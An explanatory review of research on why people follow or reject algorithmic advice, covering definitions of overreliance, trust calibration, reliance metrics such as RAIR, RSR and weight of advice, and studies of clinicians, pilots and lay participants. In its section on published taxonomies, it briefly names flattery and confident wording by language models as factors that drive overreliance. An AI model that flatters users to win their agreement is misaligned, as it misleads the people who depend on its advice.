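# Why people follow or reject algorithmic advice: cognitive, emotional and social mechanisms

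## What it means to rely on algorithmic advice

Algorithmic advice is a recommendation, prediction or answer from a computer system that a person is free to follow or reject. Examples include a risk score shown to a loan officer and a chatbot's reply to someone who asks whether to see a doctor about a rash. People can err by following such advice when it is wrong or by rejecting it when it is right. Research on these errors grew out of work on industrial machinery and aircraft cockpits, and much of it now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

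Suppose a physician reads an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and correctly sees a normal rhythm with a few early beats. But the machine's printed interpretation is atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that doctors often treat with blood thinners. She can keep her reading or accept the machine's. If she accepts the machine's, her patient may be given a blood thinner he does not need, which would raise his risk of bleeding.

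*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners followed in 10%. Those figures do not separate clinicians who abandoned a correct reading from those who never looked closely enough to make one, and a remedy that helps one group may do nothing for the other.

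Reliance is the behaviour of letting advice determine or change one's decision. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) defines overreliance as following wrong advice, and underreliance as rejecting right advice that would have improved the decision. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and keeping one's own judgment when the advice is wrong. The physician who changes her diagnosis to atrial fibrillation because of an incorrect printout overrelies. If she had rejected a correct printout and missed a real case, she would have underrelied. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) extends overreliance to include delegating a decision to a system when one should not.

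Researchers apply these definitions differently. On the loosest reading, anyone who ends up agreeing with wrong advice has overrelied. Some of the researchers whom Eckhardt and colleagues survey also require that the person started with the correct answer and then dropped it, because when the person and the system agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. In practice, agreement and influence can differ widely. Campagner and colleagues (2026) examined clinicians' decisions in four areas of diagnosis and found agreement with the AI as high as 81%, while the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied greatly between areas.

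Another definition of overreliance depends on whether the person checked the system's output. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for cases in which people had relied on a system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. They used three language models to label the reports and counted a case only when all three agreed. The yearly number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025, and their share of all incidents did not fall. In one case, lawyers filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. They accepted wrong output without checking it, so they overrelied under both the loosest definition and the one based on checking. The stricter definition does not clearly cover them, since nothing suggests that they replaced correct citations with the invented ones. If all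 six citations had been real, the same behaviour would have counted as overreliance only under the definition based on checking.

The outcome-based definition makes experiments easier to compare, because an experimenter who plants a wrong answer knows exactly which acceptances were errors. Checking can then be called verification, which means comparing advice with evidence other than the advice itself. Unlike experiments, an incident database misses most cases of underreliance, because a correct recommendation that somebody ignores seldom makes the news.

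### Reliance and trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, similarly distinguishes trust, which involves a willingness to accept vulnerability, from reliance, which concerns whether people act on the advice.

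Earlier writers often conflated trust and reliance. Eckhardt and colleagues quote the aviation psychologist Christopher Wickens, who in 1995 defined a pilot's trust in automation as the extent to which the pilot both believes it will do its job reliably and behaves as if it will. Under that definition, it is unclear whether a pilot who doubts the autopilot but leaves it on trusts it.

People outside cockpits may also rely on systems they distrust. Eckhardt and colleagues give the example of a judge who uses COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The judge may distrust the program after a bad experience but still base a sentence on its score, because there is nothing else to go on or because using the score relieves the judge of some responsibility. Conversely, our physician may think highly of the machine but overrule it because she has seen the patient's earlier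 tracings, which the machine has not processed.

Ibrahim and colleagues accept that people rely on advice for reasons other than trust, such as to save time, reduce workload or avoid risk. But they describe overreliance as the behavioural consequence of excessive trust, and as typically unintentional. Neither description fits the judge, who trusts the score too little and acts knowingly. It seems safer to treat excessive trust as one of several causes of overreliance.

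Many philosophers hold that people can rely on an inanimate object but that it makes no sense to trust one. A line of psychological research from the 1990s holds instead that people respond to computers as social actors. Lee and See agree in *Trust in Automation*, arguing that because people respond to technology socially, trust guides reliance, especially when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully. The philosophers may still be right about what trust ought to be, but their objection has less bearing on what people feel and do.

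Researchers still use terms such as "over-reliance" loosely. Jacomuzzi, Alioto and Magni (2026), in *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, compared ten earlier reviews and found "over-reliance" used both as a mechanism and as an outcome. The word cannot explain an error if it is also the name for that error. Jacomuzzi and colleagues instead treat trust as a state; reliance, delegation and verification as behaviours; and loss of skill as something that develops over a longer period.

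### Advice, automation, misuse and disuse

The terms overreliance and underreliance come from research on automation, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined as a machine carrying out a function that a person previously performed. Unlike an autopilot, which flies the aircraft until the pilot intervenes, advice has no effect until somebody acts on it. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, a paper on office decisions, lists what an employee can do with an AI recommendation: accept, modify, verify or reject it.

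The typical failure therefore also differs, because the user of an automated system can go wrong by doing nothing, whereas the recipient of advice has to adopt something. For this reason, some researchers prefer to borrow from studies of advice between people. In the judge-advisor system, a design that Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley described in 1995, the decision-maker ("the judge") gives a first answer, receives advice, and then gives a final answer.

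The boundary between advice and decision is not sharp. A physician with two minutes per tracing may let the machine's printed interpretation stand by default, and it then becomes, in effect, the diagnosis.

Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four relations between people and automation. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on it, and disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse means that designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. This can lead to misuse and disuse by operators, so part of the fault can lie with designers and managers.

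Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report for the US Army by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, already took misuse and disuse as its starting point. Later work on forecasting called one form of disuse "algorithm aversion", which *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* describes as the reluctance of human forecasters to use superior but imperfect algorithms.

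Lee and See added the concept of calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it can lead to disuse. They also pointed out that people can rely on a system to varying degrees.

Calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance, though. Suppose the machine reads 90 of 100 tracings correctly and the physician, working alone, reads 80 correctly. If she knows both figures but cannot tell which printouts are wrong, her best policy is to accept them all. Her trust then matches the machine's capability exactly, yet she still follows wrong advice ten times. To do better, she needs some sign that a particular printout is wrong. Much of the research on reliance concerns why people miss such signs, or notice them and follow the advice anyway.

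### Three kinds of mechanism at three levels

Researchers offer three kinds of explanation. Cognitive mechanisms concern attention, effort, and beliefs about how accurate the system and the user are. One example is automation bias, in which people use an automated recommendation instead of searching for information themselves. Emotional mechanisms concern feelings about the system or the decision. Social mechanisms concern how people treat the system as a partner and how they are influenced by colleagues, superiors, and anyone who may later ask why they ignored its advice.

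Each kind can operate at three levels. The individual level covers processes within one person, the interaction level covers the exchange between a person and an algorithm, and the system level covers organisations, markets and populations.

| | Individual level | Interaction level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | A person short of time accepts an answer without checking it | Users take fluent, confident wording as a sign of accuracy | Widespread offloading of work wears away the expertise that checking requires |
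| Emotional | People with high attachment anxiety adopt more advice from AI | Supportive wording creates emotional trust, which goes with following low-risk advice | Many people turn to AI for comfort, and communal sources of support weaken |
| Social | A person shifts a moral judgment towards an algorithm's, as they might towards a group's | Users take apparent social understanding as evidence of factual accuracy | People see others use AI unchecked and come to regard this as normal |

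The evidence behind these entries is uneven. For the cognitive row, Ibrahim and colleagues draw on a large body of work on limited time and mental capacity, and *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* likewise warns that users infer correctness from the quality of the presentation. The system-level entry comes from Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose early on while their expertise gradually eroded, and they note that supervising an AI system requires the expertise that using it may erode. Because the study covers only one profession, it is limited evidence about a whole population.

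In the emotional row, the individual entry comes from a Chinese study, *谁更听信AI?* ("Who is more inclined to listen to AI?"). As attachment anxiety rose, participants adopted more advice from AI, but their adoption of human advice did not change significantly. The researchers suspect that AI advice appeals to people who want support and fear rejection. The interaction entry comes from Su (2026). *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice* varied the AI's style (supportive or precise), the level of risk, and the subject (cybersecurity or public health). Supportive language raised emotional trust, which is based on feelings such as comfort, warmth or security, but this trust predicted adherence only when the risk was low. Cognitive trust, which is based on judged competence and reliability, was the strongest predictor throughout.

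The emotional entry at system level is the weakest in the table. Denton and colleagues argue that when large parts of a community take their emotional troubles to AI, shared ways of coping may weaken. This is a prediction about well-being, and it applies to reliance on advice only if we assume that people who lean on a chatbot for comfort also follow more of its advice.

In the social row, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) observes that people's shifts towards an algorithm's moral judgments look like ordinary conformity, but the mechanisms may differ. People conform to groups partly because they fear rejection, and it is hard to see how an algorithm could reject anyone. If they follow it only because they think it knows better, the example belongs in the cognitive row. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* proposes the interaction entry as a way to join literatures that had largely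 developed apart. The entry on unchecked use comes from *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation in which seeing others accept AI reduces verification and can set off a cascade. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that the mechanism produced it in any real population.

### How published schemes divide the same ground

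No published taxonomy appears to combine exactly these three kinds with these three levels. The table is therefore only a way to organize the literature, and nobody has shown that the mind or the workplace is divided this way.

Ibrahim and colleagues divide the factors that affect reliance into model, system and user factors. Model factors include human-like language, flattery and expressions of certainty. System factors are features of product design, such as explanations, interfaces and deliberate friction, rather than features of an organisation or a population. User factors include cognitive capacity, experience and cognitive biases. This division is useful for deciding what to fix, because each category corresponds to someone who could fix it. It is less useful for explaining why a factor works. For example, flattery counts as a model factor whether it works by pleasing users or by persuading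 them that they were right.

In a 2015 review of research on trust in automation, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir sorted trust by its source. Dispositional trust reflects a person's stable tendencies, situational trust depends on circumstances such as risk and time pressure, and learned trust comes from experience with the system. Their model handles change over time better than a three-by-three table can. But it covers only trust, and as the example of the judge with the COMPAS score shows, trust alone does not determine what people do.

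Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley's *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) distinguishes cognitive trust from emotional trust, and these correspond fairly well to two of the table's rows. The paper has no third category for social mechanisms, and it links a system's human-like features to emotional trust in particular.

Several newer schemes match the table in one dimension and depart from it in the other:

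- *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) has nearly the same levels (individual, organisational and ecosystem), but its mechanisms are trust and calibration, effort and motivation, learning and skill formation, and agency and control.
- *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026) has cognitive, affective and social layers, plus one for the self. It ties each to a single scale, with cognition at the bottom and social relations at the top, which leaves no obvious room for a cognitive process that runs through a whole profession.
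- Denton and colleagues cover cognitive, social, affective and identity effects in individuals and in society at large. What they classify is long-term harm, however, and a person can overrely once without any lasting harm.
- *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) sorts 35 harms from AI companions into individual, dyadic (between user and companion) and social ones, and treats emotional overreliance separately as a set of 14 behaviours.

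The kinds also overlap more than any of these schemes suggests. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of problematic AI use, separated cognitive overreliance from emotional attachment and compulsive use, but found that cognitive overreliance was itself correlated with academic stress and negative emotions. A student who hands an essay to a chatbot because she is tired and afraid of failing would fit two rows of the table.

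## How reliance is measured

Most experiments on appropriate reliance use the judge-advisor design, in which participants answer before seeing the advice and again afterwards, so that experimenters can attribute a change to the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and participants gave a first answer in 20 of them.

Asking people for a first answer may itself change what they do, because it makes them think before they see the advice. Designers use the same step, called cognitive forcing, to reduce overreliance. In a clinic, physicians usually get the tracing and the machine's interpretation on one sheet, so an experiment that makes them commit to a reading first may find less overreliance than occurs in the clinic.

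### Weight of advice

When answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first says 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 120 has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person kept their first answer, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted the advice. Someone who overshoots to 150 gets 1.25, and someone who moves away from the advice to 90 gets −0.25. Researchers often trim values below 0 or above 1 so that a few odd answers do not dominate the average. If the first answer already equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the case is excluded.

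The formula for weight of advice does not include the correct answer. The person in the example scores 0.5 whether the true value was 100, in which case the advice misled her, or 140, in which case she should have moved twice as far.

### Switching, RAIR and RSR

A yes/no answer cannot move halfway, so researchers count switches instead. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the advised answer. It also ignores whether the advice was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed two separate measures:

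- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the advice is right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that people keep when the advice is wrong.

A person who always knew whether to believe herself or the system would score 1 on both measures. Neither measure includes cases in which the person's first answer and the advice agree.

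Suppose two groups each face 200 yes/no cases in which the advice contradicts their first answer. The advice is right in 120 cases and wrong in 80, so the first answer is wrong in the 120 and right in the 80.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the advice is right (120 cases) | 90 | 108 |
| Switches when the advice is wrong (80 cases) | 40 | 56 |
| Switch fraction | 130/200 = 0.65 | 164/200 = 0.82 |
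| RAIR | 90/120 = 0.75 | 108/120 = 0.90 |
| RSR | 40/80 = 0.50 | 24/80 = 0.30 |
| Correct final answers | 90 + 40 = 130 | 108 + 24 = 132 |

Group B follows the advice 34 more times than group A but gains only two correct answers, because 18 of its extra switches correct a mistake and 16 create one. Looking only at accuracy would hide this difference in behavior, while RAIR alone would make group B seem much better at using advice.

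The example separates willingness to follow advice from discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. The switch fraction measures willingness. A simple measure of discrimination is how much more often people switch when the advice is right than when it is wrong. Group A switches 75% of the time when the advice is right and 50% when it is wrong, a gap of 25 points. Group B's rates are 90% and 70%, a gap of 20 points. Psychologists often prefer d′, a measure from signal detection theory that corrects for a general readiness to switch, and on d′ group B scores slightly higher (0.76 against 0.67). So the groups discriminate about equally well and differ mainly in willingness.

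Group B's small lead in accuracy also depends on how often the advice is right. If the advice had been right in 100 cases and wrong in 100, the same switching rates would have given group A 125 correct answers and group B 120.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off when comparing ways of explaining an AI's advice. RAIR was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher when explanations included examples than when they only identified the features behind a prediction. But RSR was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. Both ranges are wide, so either effect could be trivial or large.

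### Following more without discriminating better

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant judged 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, a language model. The model had assessed each car from its photographs, from its technical specifications, and from both together. The researchers chose 64 listings so that the advice based on both was right on 75% of them. Some participants saw only this combined advice, and others also saw the separate assessments, an explanation, or both.

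Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overriding did harm more than twice as often as it did good. Participants could tell right advice from wrong a little, since they overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and about 28% of the right advice. Harmful overrides were still more common because there was three times as much right advice to override.

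The richer displays hardly helped participants tell right advice from wrong. Between the plainest display and the fullest, adherence to right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but overriding of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The gap between how often participants followed right and wrong advice grew only from about 12 points to about 13. Final accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, mostly because participants followed more advice from a system that was usually right. If they had accepted all the advice, they would have scored about 75%.

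Showing the separate assessments changed how people relied on the advice only when the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict. In those cases, people followed correct advice more often (80.0% rather than 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% rather than 37.5%). But the combined advice was no more accurate when the two assessments agreed than when they conflicted. Mishra and colleagues suggest that people took agreement as confirmation, even though both assessments came from the same model and could share its errors.

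This experiment did not record participants' answers before they saw the advice, so nobody can compute RAIR or RSR from it. Its main measure of "appropriate reliance" was whether the final answer was correct, and explanations raised that accuracy by about three percentage points. Explanations had made people follow the advice more, without making them detectably better at telling right advice from wrong, but this became clear only when the researchers analysed right and wrong advice separately. The sample was too small to reliably detect differences in accuracy below 3.7 points, so the experiment could have missed a small gain.

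### What trust ratings predict

Many researchers also ask participants how they feel about the system. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 included self-reports, such as ratings of trust or confidence. Researchers need to test how closely these ratings match behaviour.

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) studied reliance on AI advice among 223 dermatologists. The doctors rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw a simulated AI's rating, and could then revise their own. The researchers told the doctors that the AI was about 80% accurate and had it give wrong ratings for 5 of the 24 images.

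The advice raised the doctors' average accuracy by only about one percentage point, to 65%. If they had accepted all of it, their accuracy would have been 79%. RAIR was 10% (139 of 1,384 cases) and RSR was 86% (487 of 569), so the doctors mostly kept their first answers, whether or not those answers were right.

In the same data, the overreliance rate depends heavily on how it is measured. After wrong advice, the doctors gave a wrong final answer in 625 of 1,115 cases, which is a rate of 56% if every such answer counts as overreliance. But in 543 of those 625 cases, the doctor's first answer was also wrong. When their first answer was right, doctors switched to a wrong one after wrong advice in 82 of 569 cases, or 14%. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that judged reliance by final answers and ten that used RAIR and RSR, so a reader cannot safely compare overreliance rates across them.

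The scoring may also have lowered RAIR. Küper and colleagues counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong, whatever the lesion was. A doctor who moved from 20 to 50 after the AI rated a malignant lesion at 80 would have a weight of advice of 0.5 but add nothing to RAIR. Still, the average weight of advice was only about 0.1, so the doctors moved little by that measure too.

Trust had a modest relationship with the weight of advice, RAIR and RSR. It explained 5.8% of the variance in the weight of advice. The paper reports much higher figures for RAIR and RSR, 24.1% and 21%, but these are inconsistent with its F values of 13.9 and 10.2. In a regression with one predictor and 222 residual degrees of freedom, the share of variance explained is F / (F + 222), which gives about 5.9% and 4.4%. The square roots of those shares are about 0.24 and 0.21, so the reported percentages appear to be unsquared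 correlation coefficients.

Doctors who trusted the AI more had higher RAIR and lower RSR. Like group B in the worked example, they followed more of the right advice and more of the wrong advice. They rated their trust after using the system, so how they used it may also have influenced the rating.

People's direct reports of their reliance seem to predict somewhat more. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance still explained only 18.1% of the variance in agreement with an AI's advice. Agreement also includes cases in which people would have reached the same answer alone.

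### When following wrong advice is the right decision

RAIR and RSR score each decision by its outcome, so they penalise even the physician from the earlier example, whose best policy was to accept every printout.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a benchmark that avoids this problem. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how reliable each piece is, and chooses whatever gives the best result on average.

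For example, suppose that half of the 200 disagreements in the worked example involve sharp images and half blurred ones, and that the advice is right in 90 of the 100 sharp cases and 30 of the 100 blurred ones. The ideal decision-maker follows the advice on sharp images and keeps the first answer on blurred ones, which gives 90 + 70 = 160 correct answers. The decision-maker still follows wrong advice ten times, but no other policy would do better on average with the information available.

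Guo and colleagues split the shortfall from this ideal into two parts. The first is the loss from following advice too often or too rarely. They measure it as the shortfall of an imagined person who follows advice as often as the participants did but picks the best cases in which to follow it. The rest of the loss comes from picking the wrong cases.

Group A followed the advice 130 times and got 130 answers correct. Following it equally often but in the best cases would have given 148, so the group lost 18 answers by following advice in the wrong cases. It lost another 12 by following too often. Group B followed the advice 164 times, which would give only about 134 correct answers even in the best cases. It lost about 26 answers by following too often and only 2 by choosing the wrong cases, partly because people who accept most advice have few opportunities to choose badly. Group B mainly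 needs to follow less advice, whereas group A would gain more from help in spotting advice that is likely to be wrong.

When Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, overreliance and underreliance in this sense caused only a small part of the loss, so getting people to follow the AI more or less often could not have helped much. This result comes from one experiment, and the method requires researchers to know how reliable the advice is in each kind of case, which they seldom do outside the laboratory.

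Jessica Hullman, who co-authored the framework, and her collaborators Alex Kale and Jason Hartline have since argued that many experiments do not give participants enough information to identify the correct answer. A participant's wrong answer is poor evidence of bias if an ideal decision-maker with the same information would also get it wrong.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Researchers also test whether a person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 effect sizes from 74 studies. On average, the combinations did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explanations and displays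 of the AI's confidence did not reliably help.

A demanding standard requires a person with AI advice to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. If a person scores 60% alone and 70% with advice from an AI that scores 80%, the advice has improved her decisions, but the combination still fails. Always deferring to the better party only matches that party's score. To beat it, a person must distinguish good advice from bad.

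Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn when to follow the AI. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only 10 studies gave such feedback in any condition.

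Berger and colleagues measured synergy as the difference in performance between a person and an AI working together and the better of the two alone, in standardised units (Hedges' g). Their estimate was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it. Where the AI also explained its advice, the estimates were −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. Explanations may therefore reduce synergy when people cannot find out whether the AI was right, and increase it when they can.

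This is still tentative. Both positive estimates have 95% intervals that include zero, and the one for feedback with explanations rests on only 24 effect sizes. No study varied feedback experimentally, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, although the results kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues added other study characteristics one at a time. In the three studies for which they had trial-by-trial data, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals. Learning to defer in this way can bring a negative result up towards zero, but a positive result also requires discrimination.

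### Unrealistic tasks and open-ended chat

Two reviews from 2026 question how well these experiments represent real decisions. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used laypeople or crowd workers, and that nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven of the studies simulated the AI. Tasks across the studies included classifying birds and finding a way through a maze. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, argue that the field has largely neglected realistic decisions.

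Unrealistic tasks may well inflate overreliance, since a crowd worker who knows little about birds and loses nothing by misidentifying one has little reason to resist advice. Küper and colleagues found some evidence for this when they compared their dermatologists with members of the public who had assigned paintings to art periods in an earlier study. The dermatologists had lower RAIR and higher RSR. But the two studies differed in expertise, subject and stakes, so it is unclear which of these mattered. Even the dermatologists worked from images alone, without a patient's history, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

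Reliance is even harder to measure in open-ended chat. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may have no initial answer to compare with their final one. The reply may contain both right and wrong claims and be more useful to one person than to another, and the advice may change as the conversation continues. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers developed most reliance measures for tasks with a fixed correct answer and advice that people simply accept or reject. To account for one kind of partly correct reply, Katelyn Morrison and colleagues have extended RAIR and RSR to cases in which the AI's answer is right but its explanation is wrong, or the reverse.

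*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that personal and moral questions may have no correct answer. When there is none, overreliance cannot be defined as following wrong advice. Researchers can plant a false factual claim in a chatbot's reply and see whether people act on it, but that only measures reliance on the planted claim. They can also record whether people check the reply against other evidence. This works without a correct answer, but it cannot distinguish careless users from those who have good reason to think checking is unnecessary.

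## Attention: failing to notice that the advice is wrong

People sometimes follow wrong advice even though the evidence against it is in plain view. The physician with the mistaken printout has the tracing in her hand, which shows a normal rhythm. If she never looks at it, or looks without taking it in, she has no reason to doubt the machine. Psychologists who studied pilots and other operators used two terms for this failure, automation bias and automation complacency.

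### Automation bias and automation complacency

In automation bias, people use automated cues as a mental shortcut, a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The phrase comes from *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' study of airline pilots in simulated flights.

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than the situation requires. If the physician stops looking at tracings that the machine marks as normal, she is complacent even if all of them are normal. Complacency concerns how people spread their attention over time, whereas automation bias concerns how they reach a particular decision. The physician shows automation bias if she sees the words "atrial fibrillation" and prescribes a blood thinner without examining the rhythm.

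Both can lead to an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A commission error means acting on a wrong recommendation, and researchers usually attribute it to automation bias. Because either phenomenon can cause omission errors, researchers disagree about whether the two are separate. Romeo and Conti (2025) describe this disagreement in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and then use the terms interchangeably.

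### Omission and commission errors in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with an automated aid to people who did it without one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each completed eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

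Half the students had a computer that announced these events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told these students that the computer could make both kinds of mistake but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but the average implies 59%.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

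Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the gap between the groups as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits, but the aid helped over the whole session. Students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, and students without it to 83.7. The aided group gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the computer handled properly, but about two fewer on the unannounced events and four fewer on the wrong instructions.

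The students underestimated the computer's reliability on average, so overrating it does not explain their errors. It was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, but their average estimate for each was about 81% or 82%. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds (correlations of −0.35 for omission and −0.44 for commission). Skitka's table supports this reading because it correlates errors with estimated failures, although the text concludes the opposite, that people who found the aid most reliable erred least. Suspicion may have made these students check the gauges more, or checking more may have led them to discover more of the computer's failures.

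### Where the attention goes

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered one explanation for both complacency and bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the paper among its references on automation bias.

Their account starts with a person who has several tasks, one of which a machine does well. The person has to act on the manual tasks, whereas the automated one seems to need no supervision, so they shift their attention to the manual ones. They then check the raw evidence behind the machine's output less often and may never see the one reading that contradicts it, or they may look at that reading but process it too shallowly to notice the conflict. Either way, they now have an incomplete understanding of the situation, which has no visible consequence until the machine makes a mistake. As time passes without incident,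 close monitoring seems less necessary, and the person pays even less attention. They may become more attentive again if they notice a failure.

Researchers need a record of what a person looked at to tell whether they missed a cue or saw it without processing it. Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch (2012) used a simulated control task that tracked which readings participants consulted before accepting an automated diagnosis. They concluded that commission errors could arise in three ways. Some participants did not check all the relevant readings, some checked them but knowingly discounted the contrary evidence, and some looked at the contrary evidence inattentively, which the researchers called "looking-but-not-seeing". A record of what participants opened can identify the first group, but telling the other two apart also requires a test of what they took in, such as asking them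 afterwards what the readings showed.

Skitka tested the discounting explanation with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. They chose which engine to shut down 18 times, each time with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, so an average of zero would show no overall preference. The average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it. In a similar scenario about an overheating car, 69 other students averaged −0.01.

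Skitka took these results as evidence that people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges, because people given both pieces of information did not favour the computer. The results do count against a general tendency to discount gauges. But they reveal little about whether people in the simulator never looked at the gauges or looked inattentively, because the students in the scenarios had no other task and had to answer questions showing they understood both recommendations before choosing.

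Evidence from pilots suggests that people who pay too little attention can also misremember seeing what they expected to see. In simulated flights run by Mosier and colleagues, pilots sometimes remembered cues that had not been present but would have fitted the automated message. A pilot's sincere report of having checked is therefore weak evidence that the check took place.

### Why experts are not exempt

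Expertise helps people interpret evidence that contradicts the advice, but only once they notice it. Experts may also have spent years watching a system give correct answers, which gives them more reason than novices to direct their attention elsewhere.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, falling from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they still got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions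 wrong.

The radiologists could see the mammogram, so they probably did not ignore the evidence completely. They may have examined the image less thoroughly once they had a suggestion, or the suggestion may have pulled their judgment towards it (anchoring). In Küper and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists rated each lesion before they saw any advice, and they seldom gave up a right answer after wrong advice. The tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that experts resist wrong advice better when they have already made their own judgment.

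### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People have little reason to monitor a system that is nearly always right. According to Romeo and Conti, a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera described a paradox in which higher accuracy reinforces trust, and people who consider a system highly reliable often stop evaluating its output critically. People can therefore be less likely to notice each remaining error in a more accurate system.

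The following table illustrates this with invented numbers. A physician receives 1,000 machine-read tracings and checks a random share of them, which shrinks as the machine improves. When she checks a tracing the machine has misread, she has an 80% chance of recognising the error.

| Machine's accuracy | Wrong printouts | Share she checks | Errors she finds | Errors that remain | Chance of finding a given error |
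|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90% | 72 | 28 | 72% |
| 95% | 50 | 30% | 12 | 38 | 24% |
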